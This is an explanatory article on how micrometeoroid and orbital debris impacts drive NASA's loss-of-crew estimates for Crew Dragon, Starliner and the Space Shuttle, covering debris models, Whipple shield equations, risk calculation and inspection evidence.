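# Micrometeoroid and Orbital Debris Risk in NASA's Loss-of-Crew Targets

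## Loss-of-crew targets and the debris hazard

NASA sets numeric limits on a space mission's loss-of-crew probability, which is the calculated chance that the mission kills or permanently disables at least one person on board. Engineers usually write this probability as "1 in N". For the capsules that carry astronauts to the International Space Station and wait there to bring them home, the overall requirement is 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. SpaceX builds the Crew Dragon capsule and Boeing builds Starliner for NASA's Commercial Crew Program. From 2015, the program listed as one of its top risks that neither company would meet the requirement, according to *NASA Commercial Crew Program*, a 2018 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress.

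Small particles hitting the capsule in orbit contributed the most to the number. Some are micrometeoroids, natural grains that orbit the Sun. The rest are orbital debris, the man-made remains of rockets and spacecraft. NASA calls the two together MMOD. The NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2017* (2018) records that MMOD damage dominated the loss-of-crew predictions for Crew Dragon, Starliner and Orion, NASA's capsule for flights beyond Earth orbit. Congress created the panel in 1968 to advise NASA on safety.

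### What "1 in 270" means

Engineers calculate a loss-of-crew probability by probabilistic risk assessment, because it can't be measured before a vehicle flies. They list the sequences of events that could kill the crew, assign a probability to each basic failure, and combine the probabilities. They usually do this with a fault tree, a diagram that connects failures through gates. At an OR-gate, any one failure can cause the next event up, while at an AND-gate, several must happen together. Analysts then combine the trees for all the subsystems into one figure for the mission. For the commercial capsules, the companies submit their evidence to NASA, and NASA's program and safety offices also make their own assessments.

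Most of the inputs are uncertain, so analysts can give each one a distribution of values instead of a single value, which makes the result a distribution too. NASA's requirements document for the commercial capsules limits the mean of that distribution. This mean can differ considerably from the result of using a single best estimate for each input. Collier and Reistle (2024), in *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, give an example with two similar components, each with a mean failure probability of 0.10 and a wide distribution around it. If a hazard requires both to fail, multiplying the two means gives 0.01. But an analyst's errors about one component probably apply to the other as well, so if one is more likely to fail than estimated, both are. Accounting for this raises the mean probability that both fail to 0.026. Reporting only 0.01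 would hide the uncertainty and, in this case, understate the risk.

The figure of 1 in 270, or about 0.37%, covers the whole mission, from launch through the stay in orbit to re-entry. It applies to a 210-day stay, because a normal stay lasts about 180 days and NASA adds 30 in case the replacement crew is late. Debris risk builds up with time, so a capsule that fails the requirement over 210 days might pass easily over two weeks.

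A loss-of-crew figure is a calculated risk rather than an accident rate. NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times and lost two crews, or about 1 in 68 flights, while the calculated figure for the Shuttle at the end of its career was about 1 in 90 (Bergin, 2015, *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures*). Flight experience will reveal even less about the capsules. A record of fifty flights without a death would have an 83% chance of occurring if a capsule's true risk were 1 in 270 and a 57% chance if it were 1 in 90, so it would hardly distinguish the two risks. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 270 with 95% confidence would take roughly 800 flights without a loss, or about 400 years at two launches a year, the capacity NASA asked for.

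The safety panel therefore warned against treating these values as an absolute measure of operational risk. New crewed vehicles differ from one another and engineers have limited test data on them, which leaves large uncertainties in the total. The panel put more trust in the ranking of causes, which was the same for both commercial capsules: debris damage while docked, and parachutes. The manager of the Commercial Crew Program similarly told GAO that the number works best as a design tool.

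That view is hard to reconcile with using the number as a limit. Given the uncertainties, the difference between 1 in 270 and 1 in 250 means very little as a measure of danger, yet it determines whether a contractor has met a requirement. The result could also depend on which office did the calculation, because in 2018 NASA offices planned to use different debris models and disagreed on whether to count inspections in orbit.

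### The particles

Micrometeoroids arrive at 22 to 23 km/s on average in Earth orbit, but many are porous, with an average density about that of water. Orbital debris strikes more slowly, at 9 to 10 km/s on average at the station's altitude, because it and the spacecraft are both circling the Earth, but much of it is aluminium or steel. These figures come from Christiansen, Lear and Hyde, in *Micro-Meteoroid and Orbital Debris (MMOD) Protection Overview*, a summary by the NASA group that tests spacecraft shielding. They regard debris as the main threat in low Earth orbit.

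The group also had physical evidence from a fabric cover, two metres across, that spent 1.63 years over one of the station's docking ports. It came back in 2015 with 26 impact marks, and the largest hole was about a millimetre wide. Engineers analysed residue from six of the marks and found that four came from steel debris and two from micrometeoroids.

A small mass carries a lot of energy at these speeds. An aluminium ball 1 cm across weighs about 1.4 grams, and at 10 km/s it has roughly the kinetic energy of a family car at 36 km/h. Christiansen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that an aluminium sphere at 7 km/s will go right through an aluminium plate four times as thick as the sphere is wide.

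The best defence against a piece of debris depends on its size. The US Space Surveillance Network routinely tracks objects larger than about 10 cm, and NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on orbital debris put the catalogue at more than 34,000 objects in August 2026, including working satellites. If one of them has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the station, the station normally moves out of the way. It has done so 41 times since 1999. Particles well under a millimetre hit spacecraft constantly and do little or no harm. Spacecraft cannot dodge the debris between these sizes, because nobody can track the pieces individually. There are an estimated 100 million pieces around a millimetre in size, and a smaller number of larger ones. The shields over the station's critical US modules normally stop debris up to about 1 cm, but visiting capsules have less protection.

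The National Academies' *Orbital Debris* (1995) estimated that, over ten years, a spacecraft with a cross-section of 10 square metres in a typical low orbit would be hit by 100 to 1,000 particles between 0.1 and 1 mm and about one between 1 mm and 1 cm. Its chance of being hit by anything larger in that time was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

Scaled down to 210 days, that is about a 6% chance of a hit by a particle between a millimetre and a centimetre across, and at most about a 1 in 1,700 chance of a hit by anything larger. The debris population has changed since 1995 and the station's orbit is not the typical one, so the absolute values deserve little weight. Against a limit of 1 in 270, though, objects above a centimetre would use up only a modest part of the allowance even if every hit were fatal. The risk from the smaller particles would be about fifteen times the limit if every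 hit were fatal, so the capsule would have to survive the great majority of those hits to meet it.

### The docked phase

A capsule spends nearly all of its mission in the docked phase, attached to the station. NASA requires it to stay for up to 210 days so that its four astronauts have an assured way home at any moment, which leaves it exposed to micrometeoroid and debris impacts for as long as they are aboard.

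The expected number of damaging impacts grows in proportion to exposed area and exposure time. A 210-day mission therefore has fifteen times the exposure of the 14-day crewed test flights that NASA planned for each capsule. The risks of launch and re-entry stay about the same regardless of mission length, so debris ranks higher among the risks on longer missions.

The most troubling damage has no immediate effect. A capsule's thermal protection system (its heat shield and the insulation on its sides) has no re-entry heat to withstand while the capsule is docked, and a hole in it may not leak air or set off an alarm. The crew may not discover the hole until months later, when the capsule re-enters the atmosphere and hot gas gets in. For this reason, NASA engineers rated the debris risk to thermal protection as high for the station's return vehicles, including the Russian Soyuz and the commercial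 capsules. They said the damage could be inspected and repaired, or the crew could stay on the station as a safe haven, but neither remedy was part of the station program's baseline plan at the time.

The delay leaves time to inspect for damage. NASA's options in 2015 included inspection by robotic arm or spacewalk, a more sheltered docking position and a shorter stay. In minutes that Bergin quotes, the safety panel cautioned that some of these options, including spacewalks, carry their own risks.

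### The floor under the total

Suppose that impacts cause the loss of a crew with probability E, and that everything else (engines, parachutes, software, fire) does so with probability D. If the two are independent, the crew comes through both with probability (1 − E)(1 − D), and the loss-of-crew probability is

P = 1 − (1 − E)(1 − D) = E + D(1 − E).

The last term cannot be negative, so P is never below E. Even if the rocket and parachutes never failed, the total would only fall to E. The bound also holds without assuming independence, because the chance of dying from debris or something else is at least the chance of dying from debris.

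Some illustrative values show how quickly this bites on a target of 1 in 270:

| Debris risk, E | Highest D that still meets 1 in 270 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 540 | 1 in 539 |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 2,691 |
| 1 in 250 | none |

The middle row is perhaps more important in practice. The target is still possible there, but only if every other part of the mission is about thirty times safer than the late Shuttle was as a whole. NASA also has a separate limit of 1 in 500 for ascent and entry combined. A capsule that reached that limit would have about 1 in 586 left for all risks in orbit, including debris.

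Before the commercial capsules, NASA had faced the same problem with Constellation, the program under which it began Orion. Constellation had a loss-of-crew goal of 1 in 1,000, and according to the panel's minutes, the debris threat made that "an impossible number to meet".

The algebra is settled, but the size of E and whether it could be smaller are open to argument. The environment only partly determines E. A capsule's designer cannot control how many particles cross the station's orbit, but E also depends on how much surface the capsule exposes and for how long, how large a particle that surface can stop, and whether anyone finds the damage before re-entry.

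The pressure shell of the Soyuz orbital module, like that of the Progress cargo ship, once had only a thermal blanket over it, and an aluminium particle 1 mm across could pierce the shell at typical impact speeds. Between 2012 and 2015, the Russian manufacturer strengthened the blanket and added an aluminium bumper spaced away from the hull, which allowed the modules to stop 2 mm particles. NASA estimated that these changes cut the debris risk to between a third and a fifth of its previous level for the same debris environment.

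Debris risk is irreducible only in the sense that it never reaches zero, because no practical shield stops everything and every day in space adds exposure. Changes in design or operation can still lower it, as the Soyuz bumper shows. The fact that some risk always remains is no reason to think the minimum is 1 in 250 rather than 1 in 2,500.

Engineers usually stop reducing the risk when going further would require more mass than the rocket can lift, or more money or delay than the program will accept, or would add more danger than it removes, as an inspection by spacewalk might. This limit is real for a particular capsule on a particular schedule, but it also depends on choices people could change, such as how long a crew stays.

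Boeing and SpaceX both changed their designs to improve their loss-of-crew estimates. Lisa Colloredo, then deputy manager of the Commercial Crew Program, told a NASA advisory committee that the companies had done "a lot of redesign work", including sturdier thermal protection, SpaceNews reported. Program officials told GAO that both had added debris shielding.

The calculated floor can also change even if the capsule stays the same. E comes from a debris environment model, which estimates how many particles of each size and speed cross a given orbit. NASA updated its model in 2014, after setting the loss-of-crew requirement, and GAO found that the new version made the requirement harder to meet.

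## How the debris risk of a spacecraft is calculated

NASA analysts calculate debris risk by estimating how many impacts severe enough to count as a failure a vehicle will suffer, on average, during its mission. They then convert that average into a probability. The average depends on which particles cross the vehicle's path, which parts of the vehicle face them, and how large a particle each part can stop. A program called Bumper, which NASA has used since 1990, combines these inputs.

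### The environment models

The Orbital Debris Engineering Model (ORDEM) estimates the flux of man-made debris for a chosen orbit and year. Flux is the number of particles that cross a square metre in a year, and ORDEM breaks it down by particle size, speed, direction and material. According to Krisko's *The New NASA Orbital Debris Engineering Model ORDEM 3.0*, the model covers particles from 10 micrometres to more than a metre across.

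No single instrument detects debris of every size, so NASA combines data from several sources, as Matney, Vavrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *ORDEM 4.0*. The catalogue of tracked objects covers everything above about 10 cm. A radar in Massachusetts detects pieces down to about 5.5 mm as they pass through its beam. For particles under a millimetre, the modellers use pits found on the windows and radiators of Space Shuttles that flew between 1995 and 2011. They simulate the launches and break-ups since 1957, then scale the simulated population up or down until it matches the radar and Shuttle data.

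NASA has a separate model for micrometeoroids, the Meteoroid Engineering Model, or MEM. Scientists usually infer the meteoroid properties it uses from the trails meteoroids leave in the atmosphere or the craters they leave in spacecraft. In 2011 the National Academies' *Compiled List of Findings and Recommendations* called MEM the best model NASA had, but recommended work on its major uncertainties, including how meteoroid speed varies with mass and how many meteoroids are wider than a tenth of a millimetre.

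### The vehicle's surface

Analysts next build a computer model of the vehicle's outer surface out of small flat elements and assign a type of shield to each. The model of the space station has more than a million elements and nearly a thousand shield types. For each element, Bumper goes through the directions from which particles can arrive and discards those that another part of the structure blocks. This step, called shadowing, matters a lot for a capsule docked to a large station.

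The risk also depends on which way a surface faces. Most debris near the station moves roughly parallel to the ground, as the station does, so nearly all of it arrives from the front and sides. Christiansen, Nagy and Hyde (2016), in *Bumper 3 Update for IADC Protection Manual*, ran the program on a simple benchmark cube with the same double wall on every face. They expected about 125 times as many debris penetrations on the forward face as on the rear one, and nearly 600 times as many as on the face towards the Earth. For micrometeoroids, which come from all over the sky, they expected only about six times as many penetrations on the forward face as on the rear. A capsule's risk can therefore change when it docks at a different port.

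### Impact tests and Whipple shields

Engineers test what a spacecraft surface can withstand by firing projectiles at samples of it. NASA's impact group runs more than 400 such tests a year. Most use light-gas guns, which drive a small projectile with compressed gas and reach about 8 km/s. A partner laboratory at the University of Dayton reaches about 10 km/s. For faster impacts, the group relies on computer simulations, according to Christiansen, Cline and colleagues in *The NASA JSC Hypervelocity Impact Technology (HVIT) Office*.

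The tests show that two thin walls with a gap between them protect far better than one thick wall of the same mass. The Whipple shield, which the astronomer Fred Whipple proposed in the 1940s, uses this principle. The particle easily pierces the outer wall, or bumper, but at high speed the shock of the collision shatters or melts the particle. The fragments spread out as they cross the gap and strike the rear wall over a wide area, so the rear wall has a good chance of stopping them.

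A Whipple shield can stop a larger particle at 7 km/s than at 3 km/s, even though the faster particle has more energy for its size, because the faster particle breaks up more when it hits the bumper. Below about 3 km/s, an aluminium particle gets through the bumper in one piece or in a few solid fragments. Between about 3 and 7 km/s, it breaks into more pieces as the speed increases, and some of them are liquid. Above about 7 km/s, it becomes mostly fine droplets.

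On the station's more exposed modules, NASA fills the gap between the shield's outer bumper and the module wall. One of these "stuffed" shields has a 2 mm aluminium bumper, then a thermal blanket, six layers of ceramic cloth, six of Kevlar, and finally a 4.8 mm aluminium wall. The ceramic cloth breaks up the fragments further, and the Kevlar slows them down.

### A ballistic limit equation

A ballistic limit equation turns the test results into a rule that Bumper can apply to any impact. It gives the diameter of the smallest particle that makes a given shield fail. In 1993 Eric Christiansen, of NASA's impact group, published the following one for a Whipple shield with an aluminium rear wall. It applies when the particle's speed perpendicular to the surface is at least 7 km/s and the bumper is thick enough to shatter the particle:

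d = 3.918 · w^(2/3) · S^(1/3) · (σ/70)^(1/3) · ρp^(−1/3) · ρb^(−1/9) · (V cos θ)^(−2/3)

The terms are:

- d, the critical diameter of the particle, in centimetres
- w, the thickness of the rear wall, in centimetres
- S, the gap between bumper and rear wall, in centimetres
- σ, the yield strength of the rear wall, in thousands of pounds per square inch
- ρp and ρb, the densities of the particle and the bumper, in grams per cubic centimetre
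- V, the impact speed in km/s, and θ, the angle between the particle's path and a line perpendicular to the surface

Cubing both sides of the formula combines the particle's terms into d³ · ρp · (V cos θ)², which is proportional to the kinetic energy of the particle's motion towards the wall. According to the equation, then, the shield fails at a certain impact energy. This threshold grows with the square of the rear wall's thickness and in direct proportion to the gap. Widening the gap adds little mass, but it takes up room that a capsule on top of a rocket may not have.

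Christiansen and colleagues, for example, plot the performance of an all-aluminium Whipple shield with a 1.2 mm bumper, a 10 cm gap and a 3.2 mm rear wall. For an aluminium sphere that hits it head-on at 7 km/s, the equation gives a critical diameter of about 5.4 mm. As a rule of thumb, a sphere can pierce a single plate four times as thick as its own diameter. A plate with the same total mass as the shield would therefore fail against a sphere about 1.1 mm across, which has roughly a hundredth of the mass of the 5.4 mm sphere.

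At 10 km/s, which is closer to the average speed of debris at the station, the critical diameter falls to 4.3 mm. For steel at that speed, it is 3.0 mm.

Bumper contains hundreds of these equations, each for a particular kind of shield or component. Deighton and Heuiser's *Broad Application Whipple Equation* points out that the analyst has to choose the right one for each surface.

### What counts as a failure

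The equation for a surface depends on how much damage the analysts will accept there. In its 2025 analysis, NASA counts any hole through the wall of the station's pressurised modules as a failure, however small. A thermal protection tile could fail without being perforated, if a crater were deep enough for re-entry heat to reach the structure underneath.

These criteria determine which particles matter. Because small particles far outnumber large ones, most failures come from particles only slightly larger than the shield can stop. For the station's well-protected US modules, the dangerous debris is about a centimetre across, according to NASA. For most robotic satellites and any vehicle with thinner shields, it is closer to a few millimetres.

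### From impacts to a probability

For each surface element, Bumper now has a critical diameter for every combination of speed, direction and density. It looks up the flux of particles at least that large in ORDEM and MEM and adds up the results. The total, F, is the number of critical impacts per square metre per year. An element with area A that stays in orbit for t years should receive N = F · A · t critical impacts on average.

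To turn N into a probability, divide the mission into n short intervals. In each one the chance of a critical impact is N/n. If impacts happen independently of one another, the chance of getting through every interval unharmed is

(1 − N/n)^n,

which approaches exp(−N) as the intervals become shorter. For the whole vehicle, multiply these chances for all the elements. The exponents add, so the probability of at least one critical impact is

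P = 1 − exp(−Σ F · A · t).

A hypothetical capsule has 20 m² of critical surface and is exposed to a critical flux of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per square metre per year. These values are made up but plausible in size, and are not data for Crew Dragon or Starliner. Over 210 days, the expected number of critical impacts is 20 × 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ × 210/365 = 0.00299. The formula gives P = 0.299%, or about 1 in 335.

If every critical impact killed the crew, this capsule would meet a limit of 1 in 270, but only if everything else that could kill them had a combined probability below about 1 in 1,390. Other lengths of stay give the following results:

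| Stay in orbit | Debris risk of the illustrative capsule |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 in 5,014 |
| 180 days | 1 in 390 |
| 210 days | 1 in 335 |
| 260 days | 1 in 270 |
| 365 days | 1 in 193 |

At these low probabilities, P is almost equal to N, so doubling the stay nearly doubles the risk. The 30-day margin over a normal stay raises the risk by a sixth. After 260 days, the risk from debris alone would equal the whole allowance.

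### Why extra shielding has diminishing returns

The benefit of a better shield depends on how steeply the number of particles falls as their size increases. In the benchmark with ORDEM 3.0, the cube received 4.8 impacts from debris wider than 0.1 mm and 0.000002 from debris wider than a centimetre, so the flux fell on average as diameter to the power −3.2. At this slope, a shield has to stop particles about 2.1 times as wide and 8.7 times as heavy to cut the number of critical impacts tenfold. In the model NASA used in 1991, the slope was closer to −2.4, so the same reduction would have required stopping particles 17 times as heavy.

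Under the Whipple equation, the rear wall must be nearly three times as thick to stop a particle 2.1 times as wide if the gap stays the same. If the illustrative capsule had the 3.2 mm rear wall from the earlier example over its entire 20 m², a tenfold reduction would require a wall of about 9.4 mm and add around 340 kg. Another tenfold reduction would require about 28 mm and add a further 1,000 kg.

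If every critical impact were fatal, the first step would prevent about 27 crew losses in 10,000 missions. The second would prevent fewer than 3, about a tenth as many, and would require three times as much mass.

Real designers can do better than this by using cloth and Kevlar or a wider gap. They can also put the extra mass where it helps most. Bumper can map the risk over the vehicle's surface, and a small, exposed area with weak protection may account for much of the total. NASA's analysts usually find such areas, change the design or test the shield there more carefully, and then rerun the calculation.

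The slope is an average and varies with particle size. Hull's *A Proposal for Standardized MMOD Shielding for Robotic Spacecraft* shows that the curve for one satellite's orbit, about 700 km up, is steepest between 1 and 3 mm. A modest improvement in the shield reduces the risk most in that range.

The rule overestimates the benefit of the bumper added to Soyuz. The bumper doubled the diameter of the aluminium particles that the orbital module could stop. With a slope of −3.2, that should have cut critical impacts about ninefold, but NASA estimated a three- to fivefold reduction. The bumper may have been less effective against steel than against aluminium, or part of the risk may have come from surfaces that did not change.

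### ORDEM 3.0 and the current version

Earlier debris models focused on particle size and ignored differences in density. ORDEM 3.0, the 2014 update that made the commercial capsules' requirement harder to meet, divides debris into five groups: low-density material such as plastic, medium-density material such as aluminium, high-density material such as steel, intact objects, and droplets of sodium-potassium coolant from old reactor satellites.

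In *ORDEM 3.0 and the Risk of High-Density Debris*, Matney (2014) reported that iron and steel particles cause much of the risk to spacecraft. According to the Whipple equation, a steel sphere can defeat a shield at 71% of the diameter of an aluminium one, and if the particle size distribution has a slope of −3.2, there are three times as many particles above that smaller size. This may still underestimate the risk from steel, which needs a faster impact than aluminium to melt completely, so a bumper breaks it up less. For this reason, NASA put every ballistic limit equation in Bumper under review in 2012 while preparing for the new model.

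Hull describes a dramatic increase in the calculated risk for robotic satellites, some of which needed extra shielding late in their design, when it is expensive to add. The increase was greatest above 700 km.

A newer environment model can also give a lower risk. For the double-walled benchmark cube, Bumper 3 gave 0.00020 expected debris penetrations with NASA's 1991 model, 0.000023 with ORDEM 2000 and 0.000011 with ORDEM 3.0, a nineteenfold difference between the first and last. Bumper and several other codes agreed to within about 5% when they all used the 1991 model, and differed by up to a factor of nearly two with ORDEM 2000. For this cube, the choice of environment model therefore made much more difference than the choice of software. The effect of a model update on a capsule will depend on its orbit and shield.

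The current version in 2026 is ORDEM 3.2. NASA released it in 2022 to add the fragments of Cosmos 1408, a satellite that Russia destroyed in a weapons test in November 2021. NASA's *ORDEM 3.2* page explains that the modellers kept the rest of the debris population from the 2019 version, 3.1, to publish the update quickly. The debris software that NASA (2025) released in December 2025 still uses version 3.2.

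Its successor, ORDEM 4.0, is close to completion. In June 2026 NASA hired The Aerospace Corporation to review it independently over the following year, according to Govly's copy of the federal contract record, *Delivery Order for Independent Review of Orbital Debris Engineering Model* (2026).

### Where the uncertainty lies

The Poisson formula accounts for chance in which particles hit the spacecraft, but not for errors in F. If the true flux were twice the estimate, the illustrative capsule's risk would be 1 in 168 instead of 1 in 335, and if it were half, 1 in 669. Doubling the flux would therefore move the risk from below 1 in 270 to above it.

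Data are scarcest for the debris sizes that matter most to a capsule. The main radar cannot detect debris smaller than about 5 mm. A second radar, at Goldstone in California, can detect debris down to 2 to 3 mm, but it collects fewer hours of data. Impacts on the Shuttle's windows and radiators provide plenty of data on tiny particles but little on those near a millimetre. Matney and colleagues conclude that the model's uncertainty is highest around 1 mm, where the flux also changes fastest with size. Because the last Shuttle flew in 2011, even ORDEM 4.0 will depend on surfaces that returned from space at least fifteen years ago.

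NASA and the Japanese space agency plan to fly a new sensor on a Japanese cargo ship in September 2027. It will record the size, speed and direction of each particle that hits it, and researchers can use these and the energy of the impact to calculate the particle's density. The detector covers only 0.34 m² and will operate for at most six months, so the flight is mainly meant to show that the instrument works. In NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026), the team says it hopes for a later mission above 600 km, where nobody has direct measurements of millimetre-sized debris.

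Ballistic limit equations add their own errors, which are magnified because smaller particles are much more numerous. If a shield fails against particles 20% smaller in diameter than the equation predicts, the number of critical impacts doubles. The National Research Council's *Spacecraft Protection in the MMOD Environment* (2011) found that most impacts in orbit would be faster than the 3 to 7 km/s at which laboratories usually test. It also criticised engineers for drawing the equations as a line between the test shots that made the shield fail and those that did not, because this gives no measure of the line's uncertainty. The plotted limit for the station's stuffed shield, for example, is based on 21 shots.

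At the time, Bumper produced a single value for the risk, without error bounds. NASA had tried running it many times with varied inputs, but the input ranges were expert estimates based on little data. Bumper 3 can now take uncertainty distributions for both the environment and the ballistic limits. It can therefore be used to calculate the mean specified in NASA's requirement for the capsules, although the mean will be no better than the input distributions.

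The effect of particle shape is harder to judge. Engineers usually fire spheres in impact tests, whereas real debris includes flakes and rods. A rod or a disc does more damage to the rear wall of a Whipple shield than a sphere of the same mass. But debris models classify particles by length, and a flake weighs much less than a sphere of the same length. The National Research Council therefore thought that using spheres probably overstated the risk overall. ORDEM 4.0 will describe debris as cylinders, from long rods to flat discs. Engineers cannot control which way a cylinder points when it hits, so they photograph its orientation just before impact and use several shots to calibrate their simulations.

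The last uncertainty is how likely a hole is to kill someone. The National Research Council splits the risk from an impact into three factors: the probability of a hit, the probability that a hit penetrates, and the probability that a penetration destroys the vehicle or kills someone. Bumper calculates the first two. Using its output as a loss-of-crew probability assumes that the third is 1, which makes a pinhole as deadly as a hole 10 cm wide.

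For the station, NASA wrote a second program to estimate that third factor. It models what could happen after a module wall fails, such as a crack that spreads through the hull, fragments that strike an astronaut, or a loss of air that leaves the crew unconscious before they can escape. If a similar factor were applied to the example capsule, and only one in three critical impacts were fatal, its calculated debris risk would drop from 1 in 335 to about 1 in 1,000 without any change to the hardware. Evidence for a capsule's factor is hard to get, though, because the factor depends on how a damaged heat shield behaves during re-entry.

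### Checks against returned spacecraft

Engineers can test part of the calculation by counting the marks on returned hardware. For the fabric cover that returned from the station in 2015, Bumper 3 predicted about 31 holes wider than 0.29 mm, including about one wider than 0.92 mm. Inspectors found 26 marks. Christiansen and colleagues considered the predictions consistent with the observations for holes wider than 0.3 mm, and thought inspectors had probably missed some of the smaller ones.

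SpaceX's first cargo capsule, Dragon 1, provided a larger sample. It flew 20 missions to the station between 2012 and 2020, usually for about a month each, and a NASA team examined the capsule after every flight. *SpaceX Dragon Spacecraft Post Flight MMOD Inspection Campaign*, by Hyde, Christiansen and colleagues, gives the results. The team inspected the surface with a flashlight and a magnifying lens, and compared suspicious marks with pre-launch photographs to rule out scratches and tool damage. They concentrated on the side that stays cooler during re-entry, because charring hid the impacts on the other side.

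The team found 315 impact marks, or just over one for every two days at the station. To estimate the size of each particle, they used test shots into the same materials. These showed that a mark on the capsule's side insulation is about ten times as wide as the particle that made it. The largest particle, apparently steel, was about 0.45 mm across. The second largest, at 0.38 mm, was a micrometeoroid. The team then ran Bumper 3 for all 20 flights with ORDEM 3.2 and MEM 3, and the predictions generally matched the observations well.

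This is good evidence that the models predict about the right number of small particles near the station, but weaker evidence about the particles that could kill a crew. With a slope of −3.2, debris wider than 1 mm should be about 13 times rarer than debris wider than 0.45 mm, and the team found only one particle of that size in the whole campaign. The inspection results would probably look the same even if the models were wrong by a factor of several at 1 mm and above.

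The inspected surfaces had a total exposure of about 29 square metre-years, only two and a half times that of the illustrative capsule on one 210-day mission. At that capsule's critical flux, the chance of any critical impact during the entire Dragon 1 campaign would have been less than 1%.

The comparison also depends on the factor of ten used to convert between mark size and particle size. Most of the test shots that factor is based on were at 7 km/s. The chemical analysis that distinguishes debris from micrometeoroids had covered only 6 of the 40 core samples.

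The team has since gathered data from most flights of Dragon 2, the newer version of the capsule. Crewed Dragon 2 missions usually last about six months, so each adds roughly as much exposure as six of the old cargo flights. This will improve the estimates for particles approaching a millimetre in size. Directly observing the rate of critical impacts would still take far too long, because a capsule like the illustrative one would suffer only about one such impact every 334 missions.

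## The Space Shuttle: debris risk in a finished design

By 1995 the Space Shuttle had been flying for fourteen years, and NASA could change little of its design. That year the contractor SAIC completed a probabilistic risk assessment of the whole system, with a median estimate of 1 in 145 for the chance of a catastrophic failure on any one mission. SAIC got this figure by adding the risks of ascent (1 in 248) and re-entry (1 in 350), and did not include impacts by micrometeoroids and orbital debris.

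NASA had been calculating that risk separately, before each flight, since 1993. In May 1996 the Shuttle program manager set an interim guideline that planners should aim for no more than a 1 in 200 chance per mission of a critical penetration, meaning one that would cause the loss of the orbiter or its crew. NASA then asked for an outside review, which was published as National Research Council (1997). Former astronaut Frederick Hauck chaired the review committee. On his first flight, in 1983, he had noticed a pit in a cabin window, and the residue in it suggested that a chip of paint had hit the window.

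*Risk Management Strategy*, the chapter on risk limits in the National Academies' study, adds the debris risk missing from SAIC's total. For a mission that just meets the debris guideline, this raises the median risk of catastrophic failure from 1 in 145 to 1 in 84. Debris accounts for 42% of the new total, ascent for 34%, and re-entry for 24%.

NASA set the 1 in 200 limit at the worst debris risk that analysts had predicted for any single mission up to then. The limit therefore allowed whatever the program had already flown, and did not come from a judgement about how much danger was acceptable. NASA chose its limit for damage that would force a mission to end early in much the same way. It settled on 1 in 60 because an analysis showed that the Shuttle could achieve this while docked to the Russian station Mir, but later Mir flights exceeded even that limit.

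The committee recommended a limit lower than 1 in 200. It also thought NASA had put far less effort into debris than into comparable risks, such as a main engine failure. But it offered no estimate of its own and conceded that the size of the hazard was unclear, because nobody had assessed the whole orbiter's ability to survive impacts.

### Where a hole would be fatal

NASA and Boeing had identified three areas that seemed to dominate the critical risk: the leading edges of the wings, the rest of the wings, and the elevons, the flaps that steer the orbiter during re-entry. The leading edges were panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite. Until 1995, analysts assumed that any penetration of the underside of these areas would be fatal. Engineers then worked out how much a hole would grow in the heat of re-entry and how large a hole the orbiter could survive. These less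 pessimistic criteria lowered the calculated risk, although the vehicle itself had not changed.

NASA tightened the criteria after the loss of Columbia in February 2003. A piece of foam insulation had come off during launch and punctured a carbon panel on the left wing, and hot gas entered the wing during re-entry. A micrometeoroid or piece of orbital debris could damage the same panels. NASA engineers fired projectiles at samples of the panel material and then exposed them to re-entry heating. Hyde, Christiansen and colleagues report in *Micrometeoroid and Orbital Debris Threat Mitigation Techniques for the Space Shuttle Orbiter* that in some areas, even a pit that did not go all the way through the material could burn through when heated. Under the new criteria, a particle 0.47 mm across could be critical in the most sensitive zones if it struck head-on at 7 km/s.

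Hamlin, Canga and colleagues explain in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that the stricter criteria would have roughly doubled the calculated debris risk if NASA had done nothing else.

Around the same time, NASA finally included debris in its assessment of the whole Shuttle. Kelly (2005), in *Debris is Shuttle's Biggest Threat*, reported preliminary results in which debris accounted for half of the catastrophic risk and 11 of the 20 most likely ways to lose an orbiter, with impacts on the elevons ranked first and second. NASA declined to comment because the work was unfinished. The version it presented in 2006 put the risk from debris at 1 in 320 and the total risk at 1 in 67, which made debris about a fifth of the total. A change that large is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one estimate of debris's share.

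### What NASA could still change

In the mid-1990s NASA put ceramic-cloth insulation behind the leading edges of the Shuttle's wings to protect the points where the panels joined the wing. It also covered the radiators' coolant tubes with aluminium strips and added valves to limit coolant loss from a leak. After a flight in 1997, inspectors found a crater more than halfway through the wall of another coolant line, and NASA wrapped those lines in an extra layer of cloth. The radiator changes mainly protected the mission, since a leak would probably have forced an early return but not killed the crew.

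The Columbia investigators wanted the Shuttle to be at least as safe from debris as the space station. Kelly reported that NASA was aiming to reduce the risk from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 600 but did not expect to match the station, because it could not finish the necessary changes before the Shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. As heat-shield tiles wore out, technicians replaced them with sturdier ones.

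Changing how the orbiter flew was much easier. A flight rule required crews to orbit tail first with the payload bay facing the Earth where possible, which kept the nose and leading edges away from most debris. Planners received a first risk estimate about a year before launch and reworked the flight plan until the estimate was acceptable.

Experiments sometimes required other attitudes. On a 16-day mission in 1995, the orbiter spent 13 days with its left wing forward. Inspectors found a crater 17 mm wide in a payload bay door, with a 1.2 mm fragment of circuit board inside. Hyde and colleagues thought the fragment could have destroyed the vehicle if it had hit a leading edge.

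While the Shuttle was docked at the station, controllers also turned the joined spacecraft around so that the station flew "backwards" and the orbiter's underside faced away from the oncoming debris. NASA calculated that this cut the orbiter's debris risk to a third. But it also raised the expected number of windows to replace from one to three per mission, and the chance of a radiator leak from 1 in 360 to 1 in 120. NASA accepted more damage to parts that it could replace after landing, and a higher chance of a shortened mission, in exchange for a lower chance of losing the crew.

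### Late inspection

From 2005, crews inspected the heat shield for launch damage early in each flight. In 2006, NASA added a second inspection near the end of the flight to look for debris damage. The crew used the robotic arm to sweep a 15-metre boom along the leading edges and around the nose cap. Sensors on the boom's tip could detect marks as small as 2 mm, and specialists on the ground examined the images. In the most sensitive zones, a bare patch about 2.3 mm across could be critical, so the inspection had little margin.

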